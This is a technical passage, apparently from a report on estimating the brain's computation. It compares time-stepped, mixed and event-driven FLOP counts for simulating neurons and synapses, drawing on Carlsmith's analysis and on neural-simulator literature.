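Some theories of memory give each synapse many variables. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that a synapse's strength depends on a chain of linked quantities, some fast and some slow, which would help a brain learn new things without overwriting old ones. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues tested the idea in artificial learning systems in 2018, with 30 extra variables per synapse. At one FLOP per variable per millisecond, 10^14 such synapses would need 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the extra variables alone. But Carlsmith reports that the extra variables made the program take only 1.5 to 2 times as long. He isn't sure of the details, but the result is a reason not to assume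 that the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of variables.

Even so, these changes justify a charge at every step only if a program cannot catch up on them when the next spike arrives.

### The information in a silence

The absence of a spike can be informative, so an account of the brain that treated silence as meaningless would be wrong. If a synapse receives spikes at random, at an average of 1 Hz, a spike in a given millisecond has a probability of 0.001 and carries about 10 bits of information. A silent millisecond has a probability of 0.999 and carries only 0.0014 bits, but the 999 silent milliseconds in an average second together carry about 1.4 bits, or an eighth of the total.

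However, information and arithmetic are different quantities. An event-driven program already stores the time of the last spike, which is a complete record of the silence since then.

A neuron under steady excitation may stay below its threshold only because other cells keep sending it inhibitory spikes. When those spikes stop, its potential climbs and may cross the threshold when no spike is arriving. A program that checks for a crossing only when it delivers a spike will miss it. To catch the crossing, the program must either predict it or check the neuron at regular intervals.

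The need to check whether a neuron stays silent can justify charging for every neuron at every time step, but not for every synapse, because the check is on the neuron's potential. Checking 86 billion neurons every millisecond takes 8.6 × 10^13 checks per second, less than a thousandth of the 10^17 visits per second needed to cover 10^14 synapses at the same rate.

### Signals that do not wait for spikes

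The case for regular updates is much stronger at electrical synapses. There, channels called gap junctions join two cells directly, and current flows between them in either direction whenever their membrane potentials differ. It can pass in a fraction of a millisecond, and it carries voltage changes too small to cause a spike. If g is the conductance of the connection and V₁ and V₂ are the two potentials,

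current = g × (V₁ − V₂)

Both potentials vary continuously, so no single event determines when to calculate the current. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that one can model a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step.

If every update takes the same number of FLOPs, a gap junction that updates 1,000 times a second uses as many FLOPs as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith concludes that gap junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses for their updates not to dominate. With 10^14 chemical synapses, the two totals are equal at 10^11 gap junctions, or slightly more than one per neuron. If neurons fire at 0.1 Hz instead, the totals are equal at 10^10 gap junctions, or about one for every nine neurons.

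The threshold may be even lower, because each update takes four FLOPs. The formula requires a subtraction and a multiplication, and the program must then add the current to one cell and subtract it from the other. If each chemical synapse has one event per second and each event takes one FLOP, 2.5 × 10^10 electrical connections would require as much computation as all the chemical synapses.

Textbooks describe electrical synapses, or gap junctions, as much rarer than chemical ones, which could mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. At one in a hundred, updating 10^12 electrical synapses 1,000 times a second would take 10^15 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. That is ten times the event-driven total for 10^14 chemical synapses at 1 Hz, so leaving out gap junctions could make the event-driven figure much too low. But it is only a hundredth of the time-stepped total of 10^17 FLOP/s.

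The experts Carlsmith consulted differed about how much computation is needed to model gap junctions. Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model, because they are roughly linear and involve no delay. According to Marblestone, some pairs of cells are so tightly coupled that modellers treat them as one neuron, in which case the connection adds no computation. Larson thought gap junctions could contribute to near-chaotic behaviour, which might take a lot of computation to reproduce. Carlsmith guesses that they add little to the total, but he bases this mainly on his sense that experts consider them minor.

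Some chemical synapses also work without spikes. The light-sensitive cells of the retina, and certain other neurons in early sensory systems and in invertebrates, release neurotransmitter continually, in amounts that follow their membrane potential. Some neurons in the lobster's stomach circuit both spike and release neurotransmitter this way. Time-stepped accounting is the natural method for such synapses because their input is almost never zero. The same would be true for the whole brain if most human synapses worked this way, but the known examples are too specialised to suggest that they do.

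A related effect occurs in neurons that do spike, where small voltage changes before a spike can alter how much neurotransmitter it releases. An event-driven program can handle this by looking up the sending cell's recent voltage when the cell spikes, without visiting the synapses between spikes. The effect also fades with distance along the axon, and in most studies the voltage change had to last between 100 milliseconds and several seconds to produce it.

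### Caution and the chip analogy

Another argument, from ignorance, doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. A modeller can safely skip a synapse only if they know that nothing important is happening there. Neuroscientists still disagree about which details matter, so updating every synapse looks like the cautious choice. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying, which is a reason to expect hidden complexity. Carlsmith replies, in his discussion of learning, that being unable to rule out a large requirement doesn't make it the best guess.

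His main objection to high estimates is an analogy with computer chips. The V100 card has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The card performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

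Carlsmith also cites a case in which programmers simulated a chip this way. They modelled each transistor of the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran at about a million ticks per second. On a computer running at about a billion ticks per second, the simulated chip ran at about a thousand, so each of its ticks took about a million ticks of the computer.

The analogy uses the time-stepped formula, with one charge per component per tick, but leaving out the idle transistors would do little to correct the estimate. If only one transistor in ten switched at each tick, an event-driven count would still come to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 20,000 times too many. Most of the error comes from using transistors as the unit. The V100 has about 200,000 of them for every FLOP it completes in a tick, because arithmetic circuits, memory and control all need large numbers of transistors. Carlsmith therefore treats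 the analogy as a warning about any estimate that counts synapses or spikes, including his own. The analogy gives no reason to prefer 10^14 to 10^17.

The comparison does expose one weakness specific to time steps. A chip's designers set its clock speed, but the brain has no master clock that ticks every millisecond, so the programmer has to choose the 1,000 steps per second used in the time-stepped formula.

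Ignorance can also produce estimates that are too low, a possibility Carlsmith calls "underkill". A model that leaves out the level at which the brain does its work may fail at the brain's tasks, however efficiently it runs. He compares a neuron model that predicts spikes fairly well to a statistical model of conversation that might predict common sounds, changes in volume and whose turn it is to speak, but be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

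Updating a model more often does not make it more detailed, though. A synapse with one fixed weight has the same effect on the receiving neuron whether a program processes it once or a thousand times a second. To avoid underkill, a modeller has to give the synapse a state that changes between steps, and one FLOP per step is soon too few. A single decaying conductance takes one multiplication per step, which leaves no FLOPs for vesicles or learning. Anyone who counts FLOPs for idle synapses on biological grounds should therefore expect a total above 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, unless much of that biology turns out not to matter.

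## The case for a mixed count: neurons at every step, synapses only on spikes

A program can check whether a silent neuron is about to fire without processing its synapses, so mixed accounting counts computation for every neuron at every time step, but for a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Many of the programs neuroscientists use to simulate large networks divide the work this way.

### How C2 divides the work

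C2 is a simulator of the cerebral cortex that IBM built for its Blue Gene supercomputers. Carlsmith cites it, as described in a 2009 paper by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, as an example of a simulation that doesn't update every synapse at every time step. IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha had already described the algorithm in *FAQs and Summary* (2007), for a network on the scale of a rat's cortex. At each step of, say, 1 ms, the program updates every neuron and checks whether it fires. When a neuron fires, the program creates an event for each of its outgoing and incoming synapses. A synapse changes state only when it receives an event, and it then changes the state of the receiving neuron if necessary.

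The events at incoming synapses are for learning. C2's synapses strengthen or weaken according to the relative timing of spikes in the sending and receiving neurons, so each synapse needs an update whenever either neuron fires. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, that makes two updates per synapse per second.

Modha's network had about 55 million neurons and 448 billion synapses. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, each second of simulated time takes 896 billion synaptic updates, plus 55 billion neuron updates if each neuron is updated every millisecond. Updating the neurons at every step therefore adds only about 6% to the number of updates. Updating every synapse at every step would take 448 trillion updates per second, 500 times as many synaptic updates as C2 makes. Modha concludes that synapses dominate the computation, as well as the memory and communication. The running time rose in proportion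 to the firing rate, which fits this conclusion.

Two years later, the largest network in Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, and C2 now updated its neurons every 0.1 ms. If the neurons fire at 1 Hz and each synapse again gets two updates per spike, that is 1.7 × 10^13 synaptic updates and 1.6 × 10^13 neuron updates per second. The shorter step multiplied the neuron updates by ten but did not change the number of synaptic updates, so the neurons' share of the total rose from negligible to about half.

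Like the pure event count, this scheme leaves out gap junctions. *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* (2021) describes how simulators came to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, and lists the widely used simulators Auryn, Brian2, NEURON and NEST among those that do this. The method also saves work outside IBM's machines. In *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* (2020), a program that updated synaptic currents only for neurons that had just spiked ran faster than one that stepped through everything, and it scaled better as the network grew.

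### What each scheme costs

The standard formulas come from *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, 2007), a review of the available methods and software. Let N be the number of neurons, p the average number of synapses per neuron, F the mean firing rate and dt the time step in seconds. A program that delivers every spike makes N × p × F deliveries per second of brain time. Brette and colleagues treat this number of synaptic events as the minimum that a good algorithm should aim for, to within a constant factor.

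For a clock-driven program, they give

Clock-driven cost = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

c_U is the computation needed to update one neuron for one step, and N/dt is the number of these updates per second. The second term covers the spikes. F × N spikes occur per second, each goes to p targets, and each delivery takes c_P, which is usually little more than the computation needed to add a weight. If spikes take time to travel, the program must also store each delivery and retrieve it later. This adds slightly to the computation per delivery, by an amount that doesn't depend on the length of the time step.

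Despite its name, this formula gives the mixed count, because it has no term for synapses where no spike arrives. Brette and colleagues leave that term out because they assume that the number of quantities to update grows with the number of neurons. This is true when a few running totals per neuron can represent the after-effects at all its synapses. If every synapse needed its own update at every step, the first term would be roughly p times larger and the formula would give the full time-stepped count. "Clock-driven", as simulator builders use the word, thus usually implies a total much smaller than 10^17 FLOP/s.

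For a program that is event-driven throughout, the cost is approximately

Event-driven cost = (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

The time step has disappeared, and the program now repeats every operation each time a spike arrives. It brings the receiving neuron up to date (c_U), calculates when that neuron will next fire (c_S), and adds events to a time-ordered queue or removes them (c_Q). The program needs to calculate the next spike if a neuron can fire between arrivals, for example because its input current builds up gradually. Any new arrival can then cancel, delay or bring forward the predicted spike, so the program has to recalculate it and move it in the queue. When inputs act instantly, a neuron can fire only as a spike arrives, so c_S drops out and the queue becomes simple and needs little computation.

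The update cost c_U differs between the two formulas. A clock-driven program always advances a neuron by the same interval, so it can calculate the decay over that interval once and reuse it. An event-driven program has to recalculate the decay at each update because the time since the last one varies. More generally, Brette and colleagues expect each spike to require more computation in an event-driven program than in a clock-driven one, where it requires only additions.

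They also give a condition for the neuron updates to be negligible in the clock-driven formula:

(c_P / c_U) × F × p × dt must be much greater than 1

The product F × p × dt is the number of spikes that reach one neuron during one step. It equals 1 for a firing rate of 1 Hz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a step of 0.1 ms. Updating a neuron usually takes more computation than delivering a spike, so in this case neuron updates probably account for most of the computation.

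### One neuron under three counts

The following figures are illustrative arithmetic for a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose synapses each receive spikes at 1 Hz. Delivering a spike takes one FLOP, as does visiting an idle synapse in the time-stepped count. Updating the neuron for one millisecond takes 5 FLOPs, the low end of the range that Carlsmith takes from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich for models of this type. The one-jump update that an event-driven program makes at each arrival takes about 13, ten of them for the exponential. (Storing times in units of τ avoids the division.)

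| Scheme | FLOP/s with 1,000 synapses | FLOP/s with 10,000 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse and the neuron at every step | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000,000 |
| Mixed | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Event-driven throughout | 13,000 | 130,000 |

The mixed count is 5,000 FLOPs for a thousand neuron updates plus one FLOP per arriving spike, while the event-driven count is 13 FLOPs per arriving spike.

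With 1,000 synapses, dropping the idle ones removes 999,000 of about 1,005,000 FLOPs. Only 5,000 of the remaining FLOPs belong to the neuron, so skipping idle neurons could save at most that many, and the event-driven program uses more. This is because a neuron is seldom idle, although its synapses nearly always are. If its inputs arrive at random, one per millisecond on average, only about 37% of steps have no input. With 10,000 synapses, fewer than one step in 20,000 has no input.

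The event-driven program wins when inputs are rare enough. If R spikes reach the neuron each second, the two costs are equal when

5,000 + R = 13 × R

which gives R of about 417. Above roughly 400 inputs a second the mixed scheme is cheaper, and below that the event-driven one is. A neuron with 1,000 synapses at 0.1 Hz receives only 100 inputs a second, and would take 5,100 FLOP/s under the mixed scheme and 1,300 under the event-driven one. Carlsmith's ranges, 1,000 to 10,000 synapses at 0.1 to 1 Hz, allow anything from 100 to 10,000 inputs a second, so they don't settle which is cheaper for a typical neuron. The crossover also depends on the step. If the neuron needed an update every 0.1 ms at the same 5 FLOPs, it would move up to about 4,200 inputs a second.

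A benchmark in *EvtSNN* (2022) also supports the existence of a crossover. The test network had two fully connected layers of equal size, so neurons in larger networks had more inputs. Without learning, the event-driven simulator EvtSNN was the fastest of those tested for networks with hundreds of neurons, while Brian2, which updated its neurons every millisecond, was fastest for larger ones. Running times also depend on how well each program uses the processor, so the benchmark is only weak evidence of where the crossover lies.

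For 10^11 neurons, the mixed count is 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 1.5 × 10^15 with 10,000. Counting only synaptic events, at one FLOP each, gives 10^14 and 10^15, but this omits the neuron's own leak and threshold check. Someone who believes that idle synapses need no computation should therefore expect a total somewhat above 10^14. With neurons this simple, though, the mixed count is at most six times the synapse-only count and still well below 10^17.

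### When neurons cost more than synapses

Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that the computation for firing decisions would be "in the noise" compared with the computation for spikes at synapses, because the brain has far fewer neurons than synapses. This argument holds if a program updates both at every step, but it fails under the mixed count. Carlsmith points out that synapses outnumber neurons by three or four orders of magnitude, but time steps outnumber spikes by about as much, so the two factors can cancel. If they do, neurons account for more of the computation, because each neuron update takes more work than each synapse update.

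How large depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith works out budgets for 10^11 neurons, all of them updated on a clock:

| Model of the firing decision | FLOPs per step | Step | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

The threshold unit, used in artificial networks, outputs zero when its summed input is below a threshold and a rising value above it. Izhikevich's model describes a spiking neuron with two equations, chosen so that different settings reproduce the firing patterns of many kinds of cell. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the separate flows of ions through the membrane that produce a spike. Its step is 0.1 ms, a hundredth of the threshold unit's 10 ms, so the bottom row exceeds the top one by much more than the FLOPs per step would suggest.

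With 10^14 synaptic events per second at one FLOP each, threshold units would add a tenth to the total. Izhikevich neurons would need about 13 times as much computation as the synapses, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons about 1,200 times as much. The Hodgkin-Huxley total, about 10^17 FLOP/s, matches what it takes to update 10^14 synapses every millisecond. An estimate that counts synapses only when spikes arrive can therefore still reach the time-stepped figure because of the computation in the neurons. The total would be higher still with the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron, which needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 for a brain's worth of neurons.

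Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, partly because simpler models predict real spikes well. A 2012 review that he cites found that such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, a common excitatory type in the cortex, and 60% to 100% in fast-spiking inhibitory cells. But Izhikevich showed that the simplest integrate-and-fire models cannot reproduce some ordinary behaviour, such as the way many cells slow their firing under steady input. His own model can, which is a reason to prefer its 13 FLOPs per millisecond to their 5. Christiano added the computer science argument that it is hard to name a function for which a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would be a useful building block and a simpler unit would not.

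The prediction results favour 10^15 over 10^17, but in most of those experiments, researchers injected current straight into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the dendrites, where much of the complexity might be.

### Dendrites on the clock

Many models of dendrites split the neuron into subunits. Each subunit adds up the inputs to one stretch of dendrite and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). The cell body then combines the results. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear function. A neuron without subunits takes 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, or 1,010 FLOPs. A neuron with ten subunits of 100 inputs each takes 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more.

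Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the increase in computation must stay modest because a dendrite branches like a tree, so it can't have more points where inputs combine than it has inputs. Carlsmith calculates that even one nonlinear function for every input would increase the computation only about 11-fold.

This limit assumes that the program already processes all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas a mixed count includes a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz, one spike arrives per millisecond and requires one FLOP. If the neuron has 100 subunits and the program evaluates each of them every millisecond, at one FLOP apiece, the subunits add 100 FLOPs per millisecond. This raises the spike-based budget about 100-fold, and Carlsmith notes that 1,000 subunits would raise it 1,000-fold. At his figure of 10 FLOPs per nonlinear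 function, 100 subunits would be enough for a 1,000-fold increase.

The multiple is smaller if the comparison starts from the whole mixed count. The simple neuron above takes 6 FLOPs per millisecond, 5 for itself and 1 for the arriving spike. Another 100 for the subunits would bring it to 106, an 18-fold increase, and the total for the brain to about 10^16 FLOP/s. The subunits might also not need updating at every time step. A subunit with ten synapses receives ten spikes a second, so unlike the neuron as a whole, it is usually idle. If each input affects it for 20 ms, about a fifth of the subunits are active at any time, and a program that skipped the others would evaluate around 20 per millisecond instead of 100.

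Neurons may need far fewer than 100 subunits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a small number would do, and the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled estimates of about five. But in one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did. Spikes use a lot of energy, which suggests that these do something useful. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take. They matter far more to a mixed count than to a fully time-stepped one, which already includes 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for the synapses, so another 100 would change it little.

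### Whether the firing decision needs a clock

All these budgets assume that a program must evaluate each neuron at every step. Most simulators do so, but that is weak evidence that it is necessary. Brette and colleagues note that clock-driven programs are easier to write and work with any neuron model, whereas event-driven programs need a formula for the neuron's state at any later time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no such formula. Several integrate-and-fire models do, and researchers have designed others to have one. *FNS allows efficient event-driven spiking neural network simulations* (2021) uses a model that has such a formula and also reproduces spike latency, the delay between a sufficient input and the spike it causes. A program can therefore simulate some neuron models without evaluating every neuron at every step, but whether those models are good enough is an open question.

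As a compromise, Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a block of time steps, then calculate in one go which spikes the neuron would have produced during the block. This seems promising because most blocks contain no spike. A neuron firing at 1 Hz spikes in only one in every hundred blocks of 10 ms.

For the simple neuron above, the program might multiply each arriving weight by the fraction that will remain at the end of the block, taken from a short table, and add the results to find the final potential. It would also add up the positive weights alone, with no decay. If this second sum plus the starting or resting potential, whichever is higher, is below the threshold, the neuron cannot have fired. With ten arrivals in 10 ms, this calculation takes about 33 FLOPs, compared with 60 for ten ordinary steps. If the total reaches the threshold,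 the program also has to go through the block step by step.

So the saving for a simple neuron is less than half because inputs keep arriving, which is also why event-driven updates save little. Blocks would help more with models that take over a hundred FLOPs per step, but nobody has a formula that covers a whole block for those models. Someone would first need to find an approximation to them that takes fewer FLOPs.

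Blocks also can't be arbitrarily long, because a neuron's spike might reach another cell and affect it before the block ends. Brette and colleagues observe that neurons can't influence one another within an interval shorter than the smallest transmission delay, so a program can safely treat them separately for that long. Delays in C2's 2007 network ranged from 1 to 20 ms, so exact results would require blocks no longer than about a millisecond, the length of an ordinary step.

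Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate goes further and counts a firing decision only when the neuron fires. It assigns each decision 1,200 FLOPs, which, as Carlsmith notes, is Izhikevich's figure for running a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for one millisecond. For 10^11 neurons firing at 1 Hz, the total is 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Running the same model continuously takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 times as much, because it covers every millisecond of each second instead of only one.

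The lower figure includes only the millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley that covers the spike itself, but whether the neuron fires depends on its earlier activity. A model must also track the membrane potential during the other 999 milliseconds to determine when the spike starts, and a simpler model could do this. At 5 FLOPs per millisecond between spikes and 1,200 for each spike, a neuron firing at 1 Hz takes about 6,200 FLOP/s, or 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. This keeps most of Sarpeshkar's saving, but only if the simpler model predicts the start of a spike about as well as Hodgkin-Huxley does, in which case it is hard to see what the detailed simulation of the spike adds.

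Varying the time step can also reduce computation without changing the neuron model. Brette and colleagues describe an algorithm that William Lytton and Michael Hines published in 2005 for Hodgkin-Huxley-type neurons. It gives each neuron its own time step and shortens the step as the potential nears the threshold. Suppose a neuron needed 0.1 ms steps only for the 5 ms around each spike, and 1 ms steps were accurate enough the rest of the time. At 120 FLOPs per step and a firing rate of 1 Hz, it would take about 125,000 FLOP/s instead of 1.2 million, and the total for the brain would fall from 10^17 to about 10^16.

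## Can the time between spikes be skipped without changing the result?

Taking longer time steps during quiet periods reduces the computation between spikes, but skipping those periods requires a formula for the neuron's state after a gap of any length. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has such a formula, so an event-driven program can update it across a gap in one calculation. Whether a more realistic neuron has one depends on its equations.

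### Which models have a formula

Linear models all have one. In a linear model, each state variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the state variables. If X is the list of variables and M is the matrix (the table) of weights, then

dX/dt = M × X

and the state after a gap of length Δ is

X(t + Δ) = exp(MΔ) × X(t)

where exp(MΔ) is another matrix. As Brette and colleagues note, Stefan Rotter and Markus Diesmann applied this method, exact integration, to neural networks in 1999. The formula holds for any Δ, so it works equally well for a clock's fixed steps and for the irregular gaps between spikes.

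For example, suppose that an arriving spike starts a current that fades gradually, instead of raising the membrane potential V at once. Let I be the current, expressed as the rate at which it raises V in millivolts per millisecond. The equations are

dI/dt = −I/τₛ

dV/dt = −V/τ + I

where τₛ sets how fast the current fades and τ how fast the membrane leaks. If I₀ and V₀ are the values at the start of a gap, the values at its end are

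I = I₀ × exp(−Δ/τₛ)

V = V₀ × exp(−Δ/τ) + I₀ × [ττₛ/(τ − τₛ)] × [exp(−Δ/τ) − exp(−Δ/τₛ)]

This takes two exponentials and a few simpler operations, whether the gap lasts a millisecond or a second.

A nonlinear model can still have a usable formula. In a real synapse, an open channel adds a conductance, g, and the current through it, g × (E − V), shrinks as V approaches a fixed value, E. The product of g and V makes the model nonlinear. If g decays exponentially, there is still a solution, but it contains an integral that a program has to calculate with a special function or look up in a table. Romain Brette published an exact event-driven algorithm for this case in 2006, and Arnaud Tonnelier and colleagues extended the approach to the quadratic integrate-and-fire model, in which V changes at a rate that depends on V².

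The Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't have one. Its channels open and close at rates that depend on V in a complicated way, while V depends on products of the channel variables. Models that divide a dendrite into compartments containing such channels have the same problem. (A dendrite with no voltage-dependent channels, driven by simple currents, is linear, so exact integration works there.)

A program can also look up the answer in a precomputed table, as Eduardo Ros and colleagues did in their 2006 event-driven simulator. Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2008), in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*, point out that such tables become cumbersome when the simulation has to be accurate. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron has four state variables. With 100 values for each and 100 gap lengths, the table would need 10^10 entries, and every extra compartment would multiply that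 number. The method saves FLOPs by using memory, which an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't count.

### Spikes that start between arrivals

A formula for the state after a gap is not enough, because the neuron may have fired during the gap. Take the fading current above, with τ = 20 ms and τₛ = 5 ms, and a threshold 15 mV above rest. Several spikes arrive together at time 0 and set the current to 5 mV/ms. The next input arrives at 15 ms. Without a threshold, the potential would follow this course:

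| Time | Membrane potential above rest |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 mV |
| 4 ms | 12.3 mV |
| 6.5 ms | 15.0 mV |
| 9.2 ms | 15.7 mV (peak) |
| 15 ms | 14.1 mV |

A program that checks the voltage against the threshold only when input arrives finds 0 mV at the first check and 14.1 mV at the second, and misses a spike at 6.5 ms.

To catch the crossing, the program must predict it as soon as the first input arrives. The equation for the crossing time usually has no algebraic solution, so the program starts from a guess and improves it in a few rounds. Later input can change the prediction. For example, if an inhibitory spike at 4 ms reduces the current by 1 mV/ms, the potential peaks at about 13.2 mV and the neuron never fires. Only the earliest predicted spike in a network is certain, because nothing can happen before it to change it.

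A neuron that receives 1,000 inputs a second and fires once a second would need about a thousand predictions for each spike, but most of them can be handled with a simple test. With these time constants, a current of 1 mV/ms can raise the potential by at most 3.15 mV before the current fades. If V₀ and I₀ are positive and V₀ + 3.15 × I₀ is below the threshold, the neuron cannot fire without further input. This test takes two FLOPs and a comparison, and the program has to search for a crossing time only when the neuron is close to firing.

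Random noise is harder to handle. If it consists of extra input spikes, the program can treat them like other spikes. But if the noise is a continuously varying current, even the simplest neuron models have no formula for the distribution of the time to the next spike. For models with at most two variables, Brette and colleagues mention precalculated tables as a substitute.

These difficulties make event-driven programs harder to write, but some can simulate whole networks. Pecevski, Kappel and Jonke (2014) built one, NEVESIM, for networks in which spikes arrive with no delay. They expected it to have an advantage over clock-driven programs that use precise spike times when neurons receive fewer than one input per time step on average. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving spikes at 1 Hz, averages one input per 1 ms step, which is right at that limit. NEVESIM can also run some components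 of a network on a clock and the rest on events.

### Steps in voltage instead of time

Zheng and colleagues developed a way to use jumps in models that have no overall formula. They divide the range of membrane potentials into narrow intervals. Within each interval, they replace the neuron's curved relationship between voltage and current with a straight line, which temporarily turns the neuron into a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The program calculates when the potential will leave the interval, jumps to that moment, and switches to the line for the next interval. New input changes the exit time, so the program must recalculate it.

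Each jump lasts until the neuron's potential leaves its current interval, so jumps are long when the potential changes slowly and short when it rises quickly towards a spike. If the potential will settle inside an interval, the exit time is infinite and the program does nothing until new input arrives. Leaving an interval affects no other neuron, so these extra events need no communication. The result is approximate, but narrower intervals improve it quickly. In the better of the two versions, halving the width cuts the error about sixteenfold for a neuron with one variable.

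Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron that received random input spikes. They compared it with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations in fixed time steps, and set both to predict spike times within about 0.1 microseconds.

| Input spikes per second | Fixed time steps | Voltage steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 3,035 s | 2,389 s | 1.3 |
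| 1,000 | 4,264 s | 2,523 s | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 64,635 s | 4,032 s | 16 |

The sixteenfold gain came with the busiest neuron, so it can't come from skipping idle time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it arises because each synaptic current starts abruptly, which forces a fixed-step method to take tiny steps to be this accurate. At 10,000 inputs a second and a more ordinary error of 0.05 to 0.06 ms, the fixed-step method took 457 seconds and the voltage-step method took 333. So for a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, voltage stepping is modestly faster than fixed time steps at the accuracy most simulations need. It should help more in a network with large silent areas, as Zheng and colleagues expected, but they did not time this.

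The method extends to neurons with more variables, but it becomes more complex. For the Morris-Lecar model, a simpler, two-variable relative of Hodgkin-Huxley, Zheng and colleagues divided the plane of possible states into triangles and used a linear approximation in each. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would need a four-dimensional version, and a detailed dendrite would need hundreds of dimensions or more.

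### Synapses that catch up at the next spike

Synapses are easier to skip than neurons because each one receives input so rarely. A synapse's state keeps changing while it is idle, but if the change follows a formula, a program can skip the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate its new state.

Short-term depression, the weakening of a synapse as it uses up its vesicles, is a good example. Let R be the fraction of vesicles available. Each spike uses some of them, and R then recovers towards 1:

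R(t) = 1 − (1 − R₀) × exp(−Δ/τᵣ)

If a spike leaves R at R₀ = 0.5 and the recovery time τᵣ is 800 ms, R reaches 0.86 a second later. Recovery is still unfinished, but the program can find R with a single calculation. Updating R for the elapsed time and subtracting the vesicles used takes fewer than 20 FLOPs per spike. For 10^14 synapses at 1 Hz, that is less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, compared with 10^17 FLOP/s for a program that updates R every millisecond at one FLOP per update. An after-effect that outlasts the gap between spikes therefore removes the advantage of event-driven accounting only if a program has to compute it in steps.

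This kind of formula also reduces the computation needed for theories that give each synapse many variables. If 30 linked variables form a linear system, a program can rewrite them as 30 independent decays and advance them all in roughly 450 FLOPs per spike. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, that comes to about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, compared with 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for updates every millisecond.

A single running total can stand in for all the synapses on a neuron only if their conductances fade at the same rate and each spike adds a fixed amount. Brette and colleagues warn that this fails for NMDA receptors and for saturating synapses, at which a spike adds less if the conductance is already high. If saturation is the only complication, a program can still compute only at spikes by storing each synapse's conductance and the time of its last spike. When the next spike arrives, the program calculates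 how much the conductance has faded and adds the correct amount to the running total. This takes more memory than storing only the total.

Learning from the timing of spikes works in much the same way. Each neuron has a trace, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then fades. The change in a synapse's weight depends on the sending neuron's trace when the receiving neuron fires, and on the receiving neuron's trace when the sending neuron fires. The weight doesn't change at other times, so its total change is a sum over spikes. A program can also store the receiving neuron's spike times and process them all when the next input arrives.

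### Learning rules that depend on voltage

In some models, such as the rule Claudia Clopath and colleagues proposed in 2010, the weight also depends on the receiving neuron's membrane potential, which changes continuously. Their rule explains experimental results that spike timing alone does not, such as how weight changes depend on the frequency of paired spikes. In a 2014 rule by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, a dendrite's voltage serves as a prediction of the cell body's firing, and the synapses change to reduce the prediction error. With such rules, a program needs the voltage throughout a gap between spikes to find the new weight after it.

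Jonas Stapmanns and colleagues, in *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules*, made two voltage-based learning rules event-based in the simulator NEST. The receiving neuron records its voltage, and when a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse reads the part recorded since its previous spike. The program visits each synapse less often but does no less arithmetic, because the synapse still works through every time step in the recording.

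A simulation can do less arithmetic by sharing results between synapses. This works for learning rules in which a synapse's weight changes at a rate equal to the sending neuron's trace multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the receiving neuron. Between spikes the trace decays exponentially, so the simulation can add up the receiving neuron's contribution once and use the result for all its synapses. Because the synapses last received spikes at different times, it has to keep a separate running sum for each of those times.

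Their formulas give the following counts for one second of a neuron with 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz and steps of 1 ms.

| Method | Visits to synapses | Weight-change calculations | Changes to the stored history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update at every step | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Update at spikes | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Update at spikes, with sharing | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000,000 |

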